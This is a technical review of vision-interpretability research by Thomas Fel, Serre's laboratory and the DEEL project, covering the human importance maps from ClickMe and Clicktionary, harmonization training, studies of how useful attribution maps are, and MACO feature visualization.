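# Aligning vision models with human perception: the research of Thomas Fel, Thomas Serre's laboratory and the DEEL project

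## Origins, 2017 to 2021: the DEEL project, Serre's laboratory and maps of what people find important

Image-recognition networks are computer programs that learn from labelled photographs to name the object in a new one. Thomas Serre, a vision scientist at Brown University in Rhode Island, his former doctoral student Thomas Fel, and their colleagues have studied whether these networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and how a person can find out what the networks have learned. This work led to Harmonization (2022), a method that trains a network to rely on the image regions that people use, and MACO (2023), a method that draws what a unit inside a large network responds to. Part of the research took place within DEEL, a programme based in France and Quebec that studies machine learning for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people.

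### Networks, gradients and attribution maps

ImageNet is the field's standard collection of labelled photographs, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A network passes an image's pixel values through a stack of layers and outputs one score per class; its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, the millions of numbers inside the layers, until the right class usually scores highest. A convolutional network, such as VGG16 or ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image, so a unit in an early layer responds only to a small patch. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

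Nobody writes down the rules that such a network follows, and reading its weights does not reveal them. Researchers usually use an attribution map instead, which scores how much each pixel affected the decision. The simplest kind, a saliency map, shows the gradient at every pixel. If $f_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ on image $x$, the gradient $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which that score changes with pixel $i$. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records how far the score drops. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activity of a late convolutional layer, which gives a coarse heat map.

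All of these methods show where in the image the evidence lies, but not what the network picked up there. If a map highlights an animal's ear, the viewer cannot tell whether the pointed tip or the width of the base mattered. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) make this distinction between "where" and "what" in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, and they designed MACO to address the "what".

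### Two games that record what people use

To judge whether a network relies on the right regions of an image, researchers need a record of the regions people rely on. Eye tracking is expensive, and people also look at things that do not help them name the object. In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) instead built an online game for two players, called Clicktionary. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, and the other, the student, sees a blank frame and a text box. As the teacher drags the mouse, small squares of the picture ("bubbles", 18 by 18 pixels in an image of 300 by 300) appear on the student's screen, and the student types guesses until one is right. Once the teacher has started, the bubbles keep coming, and each must fall close to the one before, which stops teachers from scattering them over the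 whole picture.

To make a human importance map, the researchers recorded where the teacher in each pair of players placed bubbles, then averaged the number of bubbles at each pixel over all pairs. The game covered 200 ImageNet photographs. One set of 100 was played by 46 people and the other by 14. To check the maps, Linsley and colleagues split the players at random into halves and computed the rank correlation between the halves' maps, which is 1 when both order the pixels identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.88 for the first set and 0.79 for the second. The maps were almost uncorrelated with a model's predictions of eye fixations (0.03).

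The human maps had little in common with VGG16's either. One attribution method, which passes the class score backwards through the layers and divides it among the units, produced maps that correlated with the human ones at 0.33. A sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the input, produced a correlation of 0.03. Linsley and colleagues concluded that people and networks reach similar accuracy by different visual strategies. That is a fair reading, but both correlations come from the same network, so the measured gap between people and networks depends on the attribution method as well as the network.

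Clicktionary could not grow much, because every player needed a partner. ClickMe, which ran from February to September 2017, replaced the student with a neural network, which Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) identify as VGG16 in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. The player sees a photograph with its class name above it and paints the parts that matter most for recognizing the object. The network receives only those parts and a small margin around them, with a patch of 21 by 21 pixels for each 14-by-14-pixel bubble the player places. A round ends when the correct class is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds, and faster rounds earn more points. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) reports 1,235 players and 472,946 maps on 196,499 images. Players painted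 mostly faces on animals, and parts such as wheels and cockpits on vehicles.

ClickMe's scale meant less data for each image. An average ClickMe image has between two and three maps, while a Clicktionary image has at least seven pairs of players. Two random ClickMe players agreed at 0.58 on the same image. Agreement was still 0.18 between players on different images, presumably because the object tends to be near the middle of any photograph.

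Because their partner was a network, players may have learned to paint whatever worked best for VGG16. Linsley and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Players did not know how their strokes reached the network, and the 200 most frequent players did no better in the second half of their rounds than in the first (53.61 per cent success against 53.64). In a separate experiment, 120 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Those who saw the regions that ClickMe players ranked highest reached their best performance with 6 per cent of the pixels visible, while those who saw regions chosen for being eye-catching needed the full image. The painted regions are therefore enough for recognition. Whether people normally depend on them is less certain, since the players were deliberately judging what would help.

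### The first training on human maps

The same paper used the maps to teach a network. Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to ResNet-50 at six layers. The module computes a multiplier for every location and channel, and so strengthens or weakens the layer's activity there. They trained the network to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{R^l}{\|R^l\|_2} - \frac{A^l}{\|A^l\|_2} \right\|_2$$

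where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $A^l$ is the module's attention at layer $l$ collapsed into a single map, and $R^l$ is the human importance map at the same size. Dividing each map by its length leaves only the pattern to compare. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the human maps count.

| Network | Classification error (%) | Similarity to human maps (%) |
|---|---|---|
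| ResNet-50 | 63.7 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ClickMe maps, no attention module | 61.3 | 31.2 |
| With attention module | 53.9 | 64.2 |
| With attention module, trained on boxes around the painted area | 58.1 | 76.4 |
| With attention module, trained on ClickMe maps | 49.3 | 88.6 |

The similarity score is the rank correlation between a network's map and the human map, divided by the agreement among people. A score of 100 means the network's map is as similar to the human map as one player's map is to another's. Later work by the same laboratory measures strategy alignment in much the same way, but with attribution maps instead of attention maps. The errors are high because these networks were trained only on the ClickMe part of ImageNet. When training used all of ImageNet, with human maps for about 16 per cent of the images, the maps lowered the error from 27.3 to 26.2 per cent, a much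 smaller gain.

The fine detail of the maps mattered, since crude boxes made the network more similar to people but less accurate. The 88.6 score is somewhat suspect because it measures the attention map, which training pushed towards the human maps, and a network can attend to a face without basing its final decision on it. The method also needed the special module, because without it, training on the maps left the network less similar to people than before. Harmonization later removed both limits by applying the human maps to the gradient, which every such network has.

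### DEEL and the demand for explanations

Up to this point the work was done at Brown with American research funding. A second strand, the DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) project, began in Toulouse, where engineers wanted to use machine learning in aircraft and needed a way to get it approved. According to *DEEL project*, a page by IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse technology institute that helps run the project, the idea dates from September 2017 and work started in France a year later. The institute puts the budget at €30 million and counts 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. The French side also includes ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, which absorbed DEEL in 2019. On the Quebec side, ANITI lists the aerospace consortium CRIAQ and Université Laval's data institute IID as leaders, with help from IVADO, another data institute.

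A second four-year French phase began in January 2024 and extended the work to text and combinations of text and images. The first Quebec phase cost $6.7 million and had Thales, CAE, Bombardier and Bell as industrial partners. IID's *DEEL* gives December 2025 as the end of that phase and announces a successor for 2026 to 2031.

Explanation matters for certification because of how authorities approve software. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, engineers trace what a program does back to written requirements. A trained network gets its behaviour from data, and nobody can write a complete requirement for what counts as a pedestrian. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) therefore found that existing standards do not support machine learning. DEEL's certification group, with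 members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF among others, addressed the problem in a white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). According to the white paper, explanations can give the authority confidence in the design and help an operator who must supervise the system or overrule it. After an accident, they might also help investigators find the cause and judge how far the fault extends.

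Delseny and colleagues acknowledged that methods for accurate explanations were unreliable or did not exist, and that no one had a concrete way to show that an explanation was correct. They also doubted that more explanation is always better. A driver who must take the wheel within seconds needs to know what the system can no longer do, and an account of its inner logic may only slow the driver down. They left open how much explanation certification requires.

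Fel worked between the two places. He defended his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), in Toulouse under Serre's supervision, and in it he thanks the DEEL team, the AI group at SNCF and colleagues at Brown. Serre holds posts at Brown and ANITI. In the paper on MACO, one of the two later methods, Fel and colleagues state that they did the work as part of DEEL, with funding from ANITI and American agencies. In the paper on harmonization, the other method, they credit ANITI and American funders but do not name DEEL, so it is safest to call harmonization a Brown and ANITI project that shares people with DEEL.

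### Do attribution maps help anyone?

Most tests of attribution methods at the time involved no people. The common test, called faithfulness, deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how far the network's score falls. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, another DEEL paper, asked whether someone who has studied a network's explanations can predict its answers on new images. They defined the usefulness of a method after $K$ training images as

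$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is a person who trained on the same images without them. A prediction counts as correct when it matches the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

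The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three scenarios, about 30 per condition. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. Participants trained in three sessions of five images, and after each session they predicted the network's answers on seven new images without explanations. One group saw a control map that marked eye-catching regions and did not depend on the network.

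In the first scenario, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. The second used leaves from two plant families that a layperson cannot tell apart by shape. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

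| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Attribution maps clearly helped people to find the snow. By the last session, participants with Grad-CAM predicted 84 per cent of the network's answers, against 63 per cent for those without explanations. No method helped with the foxes. Faithfulness scores, which the field had been using to rank methods, did not predict which methods would be useful. If anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful.

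Colin and colleagues found that the maps failed where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, so highlighting them is enough. Two kinds of fox have similar ears and snouts, so a viewer who knows that the ears matter still does not know what about them matters. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three datasets, and the ImageNet result comes from a single pair of classes. With thirty people per condition, the study could also have missed a small benefit. However, an earlier study had also found attribution maps unhelpful on ImageNet.

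In the thesis, Fel proposes two hypotheses to explain this failure. The first is that the network may reason in ways foreign to people, so a map of its evidence will not make sense to them. The remedy would be to train networks that reason more like people, and Fel presents harmonization as a response to this problem. The second is that the maps may be inadequate because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Fel presents MACO, together with methods that extract visual concepts from a network, as a response to this one.

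## Harmonization, 2022: training networks to rely on the image regions people use

By 2022, most direct comparisons between networks and people covered a few older networks and tens of images. In the harmonization paper, Fel and colleagues scored 84 networks against the human importance maps from ClickMe, then used the same collection of maps to train four networks to score higher.

### How 84 networks compare with people

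The 84 networks, already trained by their developers, included convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some had learned from data beyond ImageNet, and some were built to withstand noise or adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. The researchers computed a saliency map for every ImageNet validation image that had a ClickMe map. They chose saliency because it runs quickly on any network and has no settings to tune.

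If $g(f,x)$ is the saliency map of network $f$ on image $x$, and $\phi_x$ is the human map, the network's strategy alignment is

$$A(f) = \frac{1}{0.66}\;\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\;\rho\big(g(f,x),\,\phi_x\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The divisor, 0.66, measures agreement among people. It is the average correlation between two halves of the players over 1,000 random splits.

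DenseNet121, a convolutional network of middling accuracy, had the highest alignment score, 38 per cent, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent, was only 22 per cent aligned. BagNet33, which classifies an image from small patches and gets 63 per cent right, was also 22 per cent aligned.

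Fel and colleagues call this a trade-off, meaning that the best alignment available at a given accuracy gets worse as accuracy increases. The pattern was found in existing networks, and it does not show that an accurate network has to be unlike people. In their abstract, they also call the result the first demonstration that scaling laws, the regular gains from larger networks and more data, have produced worse models of human vision. The evidence does not establish this, because the 84 networks differ in architecture, data and training recipe all at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale.

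As a control, the researchers averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map, roughly a blob in the middle of the frame, and used it as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks predicted what people would paint better than this fixed map did, which makes the networks' low scores look even worse.

### The harmonization loss

The obvious way to close the gap is to add the squared difference between the two maps to the ordinary classification loss. In the thesis, Fel gives two reasons for not stopping there. The human maps are not accurate to the pixel, and their values have no natural relation to the size of a network's gradients. The full loss deals with both:

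$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| \big(z(\mathcal{P}_i(g(f_\theta,x)))\big)^+ - \big(z(\mathcal{P}_i(\phi_x))\big)^+ \Big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{CCE}(f_\theta,x,y) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The sum over $i$ is the neural harmonizer, the term that compares the network's map with the human one. $\mathcal{L}_{CCE}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta_j$, a common precaution against overfitting. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the human maps and the weight penalty count. (The version in the thesis squares each distance between maps.)

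$\mathcal{P}_i$ is level $i$ of a Gaussian pyramid. Level 1 is the full-size map, and each further level is a blurred and shrunken copy of the one before. Suppose a player painted just beside a dog's eye, while the network's gradient is largest on the eye. At full size the two spots do not overlap, so they count as a complete mismatch. A few levels down they fall on the same pixel and the mismatch disappears. Because the loss adds up all the levels, it penalizes the network less when the gradient is in the right region, even if the exact pixels are wrong.

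The function $z$ standardizes a map by subtracting its mean from every pixel and dividing by its standard deviation. The superscript plus then sets negative values to zero, so only pixels of above-average importance count.

An image of four pixels, with a single pyramid level, is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the human map be (0, 0, 1, 3). Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation 1.22, so standardizing gives (−0.82, −0.82, 0, 1.63), and clipping leaves (0, 0, 0, 1.63). Let the network's map be (2, 0, 0, 2), with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It becomes (1, −1, −1, 1) and then (1, 0, 0, 1). The distance between the two is

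$$\sqrt{(1-0)^2 + (1-1.63)^2} = 1.18$$

Most of this penalty comes from the first pixel, which the network relies on and people ignored. If training removed that reliance and the network's map became (0, 0, 0, 2), the distance would drop to 0.10. Multiplying the network's map by ten doesn't change the distance, because the map's mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold. Without standardization and clipping, the same multiplication would raise the distance from 2.4 to 26, and the network could reduce its loss just by shrinking its gradients. A drawback of clipping is that it discards the third pixel, which people gave some importance, because its value is exactly the mean.

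The network's saliency map is a gradient, so training has to differentiate a gradient. An ordinary training step computes how the loss changes with each weight. The harmonization loss contains $\partial f/\partial x$, so the step also needs the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial\theta\,\partial x$, which describes how the saliency map shifts when a weight changes. In a linear model with score $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the saliency map is $w$, so training can change the map only by changing the weights that make the decision. The connection is less direct in a deep network. Standard software can compute the mixed derivative for any network that is differentiable throughout, so harmonization does not need the special attention module of the 2018 method.

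Fel also proves a theorem that helps explain why matching maps might change decisions. If two predictors have identical saliency maps at every possible input, their outputs differ by at most a constant, because two functions with the same slope everywhere can differ only in height. The same conclusion holds for three other attribution methods, including occlusion. The theorem motivates harmonization but gives no guarantee about the networks it produces, because the method is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Human maps are available for only a minority of the training images, the network matches them only approximately, and the maps are regions that people painted, which are not the gradient of any known function.

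### What the training changed

Fel and colleagues harmonized VGG16, ResNet-50, EfficientNetB0 and a ViT, popular designs near the edge of the trade-off between accuracy and alignment with humans. Training each network on the full ImageNet training set took about a day on eight Google TPU cores. Images without a ClickMe map contributed only to the classification part of the loss.

The ViT benefited most. Its alignment rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, or from a raw correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48, and it classified images 4 per cent more accurately with no change to its architecture. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also became more aligned and more accurate. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but hardly more accurate. The harmonized networks were more aligned than any of the 84 networks in the original comparison. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley,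 Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that ordinary ViTs often rely on context such as watermarks and backgrounds, and that a harmonized ViT does so far less.

The gain in alignment is too large to be an accident of training, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. The researchers used their own training recipe, which included label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and mixup (blending pairs of images). To check whether the recipe explained the improvement, they trained ResNet-50 and VGG16 with it but without the harmonizer, and both matched their published accuracy. They report no such check for the ViT, so some of its 4 per cent gain in accuracy could come from the recipe. The results still show that a network can become much more aligned without losing accuracy, so the trade-off is avoidable.

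Clicktionary, the older two-player game, provided a second set of maps that was not used in training. The 84 networks showed a similar trade-off on these maps, and harmonized versions of VGG16, ResNet-50, EfficientNetB0 and the small network MobileNetV1 again did better than this trade-off would predict. This is good evidence that the harmonized networks did not just learn the quirks of ClickMe.

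### Does the network also decide differently?

The loss directly rewards human-like gradients, so a flexible network might produce human-like saliency maps while still classifying images much as before. A result in the paper's appendix gives some reason for this concern. Fel and colleagues analyzed the ViT with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate which patches feed into the output. The rollout maps correlated with ClickMe maps at 0.393 before harmonization and 0.38 after it, so by this measure the ViT had not become more human-like.

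The researchers propose that harmonization left the ViT's attention unchanged but altered how the network turns visual information into a decision. The results fit this explanation, but they are also consistent with a change in the gradients alone. Distinguishing between the two requires a behavioural test that does not use gradients.

The paper includes an experiment in which 199 people, recruited online, saw photographs of five kinds of animal, such as border collies and bald eagles, and five kinds of vehicle, such as school buses and speedboats. They had to decide whether each picture contained an animal, and no one saw the same photograph twice. The pictures were grey so that colour could not reveal the answer, and most of each picture was hidden behind scrambled noise. A program chose the visible region by starting at the pixel that Clicktionary players had ranked highest and expanding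 outwards, favouring other important pixels, until the region covered between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels. The program then moved the region to the centre of the frame.

Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had 550 milliseconds in total to press a key. The time limit was meant to make the comparison between people and networks fair. Most image-recognition networks pass information in one direction, from pixels to answer, and the brain's slower feedback connections have little time to contribute when people must respond this quickly.

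The researchers gave the networks the same test, counting a network's answer as "animal" if its top choice among the 1,000 ImageNet classes was an animal. For both people and networks, they divided accuracy by accuracy on the intact pictures and plotted the result against the share of important pixels shown. The curve shows how quickly accuracy rises as more of these pixels are revealed.

Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less like people. Among the unharmonized networks, BagNet33 matched people most closely, and its accuracy was 63 per cent. The ordinary ViT needed more of the picture than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. The harmonized ViT followed the human curve much more closely and was also among the more accurate networks.

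This is the strongest evidence in the paper that harmonization changes how a network decides. The ViT had never trained on partly hidden images, on the animal-or-vehicle task, or on human answers. The score depends only on the network's answers, so if harmonization had only cleaned up the gradients, the curve should not have changed.

The experiment is less decisive about whether the ViT combines features as people do. Harmonization trains a network to rely on the pixels people consider important, and those were the pixels left visible, so a harmonized network should do well when it sees little else. An average curve also doesn't show whether the network and the participants failed on the same pictures. The experiment supports the conclusion that the ViT relies more on the regions people choose, but what it extracts from those regions remains open.

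The three measures of human-likeness also agree less than the paper's headline suggests. Across the unharmonized networks, alignment with ClickMe correlated at 0.77 with alignment with Clicktionary and at 0.51 with similarity to people on the animal task. The correlation between Clicktionary alignment and similarity on the animal task was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though Clicktionary's maps determined which pixels were visible in the task. Relying on the image regions people use and making decisions like theirs are therefore at least partly separate. All three correlations rise when the harmonized networks are included (to 0.85, 0.68 and 0.53), but adding a few points that score high on every measure would raise any correlation.

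### Centre bias, the game partner and noisy gradients

ImageNet photographs usually have the object near the middle, so a network could raise its alignment score by learning to rely on the centre of every image. The average-map control limits how much this could help. Half of the 84 networks beat the average map and none scored above 38 per cent, so the map must score below 38. A network that relied only on the centre could do no better than that, but the harmonized ViT reached 72.6 per cent. Centre bias does make low scores harder to interpret. A fixed central blob would get a good share of the available points, so a score of 20 or 30 per cent does not imply that a network shares a fifth or a third of the human strategy.

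The ClickMe maps might also reflect VGG16, the players' partner, although frequent players did not get better at helping it. Linsley and colleagues point out that the average participant played 380 rounds across 1,000 classes, which left little chance to learn which features helped the network in any one class. They kept the maps from rounds in which VGG16 failed, so the network did not filter the data. On ten images that appeared in both games, ClickMe maps correlated with Clicktionary maps at 0.59, about as well as two ClickMe players agree with each other, but this is a small sample. The results from 2022 are more persuasive. VGG16 scored no higher than 38 per cent before harmonization, which would be surprising if the maps mainly reflected that network, and the trade-off reappeared on Clicktionary, where both players were human.

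Noise in the gradients is a more serious problem. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that gradients contain a fine checkerboard pattern that has little to do with what the network has learned. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same pattern as a trained one. Much of the pattern comes from max-pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The gradient passes back only to the positions of those values, leaving gaps between them. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced the pattern.

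Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the fine detail out of the gradients. On ResNet-50, this raised the faithfulness of saliency maps from 0.18 to 0.28. The filter made less difference for a ViT, which has no max-pooling. Noise in the gradients lowers a pixel-by-pixel correlation, and does so more for some architectures than for others. Part of the variation among the 84 networks could therefore reflect how they downsample, and noise may be one reason so many scored lower than a smooth blob.

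In the harmonization paper, Fel and colleagues partly addressed this objection by repeating the comparison with all the maps shrunk by factors of 4 and 16, which averages away fine noise. The trade-off persisted, and a harmonized network still had the best alignment. Linsley and colleagues used smoothed gradients in 2025 and again found that alignment rises with accuracy and then falls. So fine noise does not create the trade-off, though it probably lowers the scores.

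In his thesis, Fel applied the same measure to a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output cannot change by more than its input does. Its training used DEEL's software library and a loss designed for robustness, but no human maps. The network was more aligned than any of the more than 100 ordinary networks in that comparison, and more aligned than the harmonized ResNet-50.

Fel takes this as a sign that robust networks are naturally closer to people, and offers a theoretical reason. In the ideal case, the gradient of such a network points from an image towards a matching example of the opposite class, so it should highlight the parts that define the object. But constraining a network in this way also makes its gradients smooth, which is why Muzellec and colleagues expect their filter to have no effect on 1-Lipschitz networks. A high alignment score could therefore come from either a human-like strategy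 or smooth gradients. The score is more trustworthy when a behavioural test supports it, as the animal task did for the harmonized ViT.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Many ImageNet labels are wrong or debatable, so the most accurate networks may have gained their last few points by exploiting shortcuts in the dataset, which could partly explain the trade-off. The study covers only object recognition on ImageNet, and networks trained for other tasks, such as outlining objects, might be closer to people from the start. They also did not harmonize CLIP, a much larger network that learned from images paired with text, because training it costs too much. They suspect that a network of that size would need more human maps than ClickMe collected. Fel and colleagues have released their code, the harmonized networks and tutorials for scoring new networks against the human maps.

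## MACO, 2023: drawing what large vision networks respond to

Harmonization changes which regions a network relies on. Feature visualization shows what the network detects in those regions by synthesizing an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If the image for a fox class fills with pointed ears, the network probably associates pointed ears with foxes. By 2023 the standard method no longer gave readable images for large networks, so Fel and colleagues designed MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization).

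### Gradient ascent and its noise

Feature visualization usually starts from random noise. If $\mathcal{L}_v(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$, each step moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The unit can be a single neuron, a whole channel or a class score. Unlike training, this procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

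On its own, the procedure produces an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) relate this noise to adversarial examples and trace part of it to the checkerboard pattern in gradients. Muzellec and colleagues later filtered much the same pattern out of saliency maps, but it does more damage here because every step adds it to the image again.

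Earlier researchers had tried several remedies. Some penalized differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image at each step, which removes noise but also suppresses real edges. Others shifted, rotated or rescaled the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third group searched only among images that a separately trained generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but the viewer can't tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

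Olah and colleagues combined random transformations with a different way of storing the image. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad bands to fine ripples, and the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ finds the strength and position of each. Their optimizer adjusts the patterns and not the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The array $z$ holds one complex number per pattern, and $w$ scales them so that broad patterns grow faster than fine ones.

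This scaling slows the build-up of fine patterns but does not limit how strong they can become. Fel and colleagues used the 2017 method on a ViT to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they suspect that the scaling stops working when a network is too deep. However, VGG and a ViT differ in much more than depth, so the cause is uncertain.

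### Magnitude and phase

Suppose one wave pattern has the coefficient $3+4i$. As a point on a plane, it lies 3 units right of the origin and 4 units up. Its distance from the origin, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, is the magnitude, and its angle, $\arctan(4/3)=0.93$ radians, is the phase. The magnitude sets the contrast of the stripes and the phase sets their position. Reducing the phase to zero changes the coefficient to 5, which shifts the stripes by about 15 per cent of a cycle without changing their contrast.

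The 2017 method can change a Fourier coefficient such as $3+4i$ to any other complex number, including $300+400i$. MACO fixes each coefficient's magnitude at a value taken from real photographs and changes only its phase, so the optimization cannot add energy to fine patterns.

Fel and colleagues justify this choice by saying that phase, not magnitude, drives human object recognition. In a standard demonstration that supports them, an image combining the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another usually looks like the first. But one of the five studies they cite, by Guyader and colleagues in 2004, is titled *Image phase or amplitude? Rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process* (amplitude is another word for magnitude). The two positions may be compatible, because the mix of coarse and fine stripes could be enough to tell a city from a beach at a glance, while recognizing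 a dog requires knowing where the edges are. The case for phase is therefore good for objects but weaker for whole scenes.

### The algorithm

MACO searches for the phases $\varphi$ that maximize the unit's average activation under random transformations $\tau$:

$$\varphi^\star = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}_v\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

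The fixed magnitudes $r$ are averages over a set of photographs $\mathcal{D}$, here ImageNet. The steps are:

1. Compute $r$ once. It serves for every later visualization.
2. Combine $r$ with the current phases and apply the inverse Fourier transform to get an image.
3. Take random crops, which cover about 25 per cent of the image on average, resize them and add a little random noise.
4. Feed the result to the network, compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and update them.
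5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 256 steps in total.

Computing the gradient for the phases also produces the gradient for the pixels. MACO averages the pixel gradients over all the steps, in the manner of SmoothGrad. The average becomes a transparency mask that hides the parts of the picture the optimization hardly used.

MACO optimizes half as many numbers as the 2017 method and has no penalty to tune. It also needs no image generator, so the shapes in the picture do not come from a second network. Fel and colleagues overstate the constraint's effect when they write that it keeps images in the space of natural images, because natural magnitudes with random phases look more like clouds than like a photograph.

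### Scores and ablation

The researchers made 500 class visualizations for each of three networks and compared MACO with two baselines, the 2017 method and direct pixel optimization, both of which used ten kinds of random transformation. Plausibility measures how far a visualization is from real images of its class in the network's internal representation. FID compares the whole set of visualizations with real photographs, using another network's features. The transfer score is the percentage of visualizations that other classifiers assign to the intended class, shown here as the mean over six classifiers. FlexiViT is a ViT that accepts different patch sizes.

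| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | 2017 method | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixel optimization | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | 2017 method | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixel optimization | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Mean transfer, % (higher is better) | MACO | 81 | 64 | 91 |
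| | 2017 method | 40 | 40 | 38 |

MACO scores best in every comparison, although its lead in FID on ResNetV2 is small. The first two scores favor images that resemble ImageNet photographs, and MACO has an advantage because it takes its magnitudes from those photographs. The transfer score is more informative, but the paper reports it only for MACO and the 2017 method.

In an ablation on FlexiViT, the researchers removed MACO's components one after another. These scores are comparable only with each other.

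| Version | Plausibility | FID | Activation of the class unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| 2017 method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| 2017 method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

As the images become more natural, they activate the unit less. Full MACO reaches less than half the activation of the stripped version, so its picture is a compromise between activation and readability, far from the strongest stimulus for the unit.

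The magnitude constraint also achieves little alone. Without crops and noise, MACO's FID is slightly worse than that of the 2017 method without them. MACO's advantage may therefore come from better transformations. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested both methods with the same crops and noise. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognized more of the MACO images for all five networks in the study (13 per cent against 7 for ResNet-50, for example). This suggests that the constraint does help, but mainly in combination with the transformations.

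### What people can predict from the pictures

For a test with people, Fel and colleagues adapted a task from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). The participant sees four visualizations of a unit beside two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chooses the copy that activates the unit more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should know which square hides it.

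Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174 for analysis. Each person completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes on each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT). One group saw MACO images with the transparency mask, another saw them without it, a third saw images from the 2017 method, and a control group saw none.

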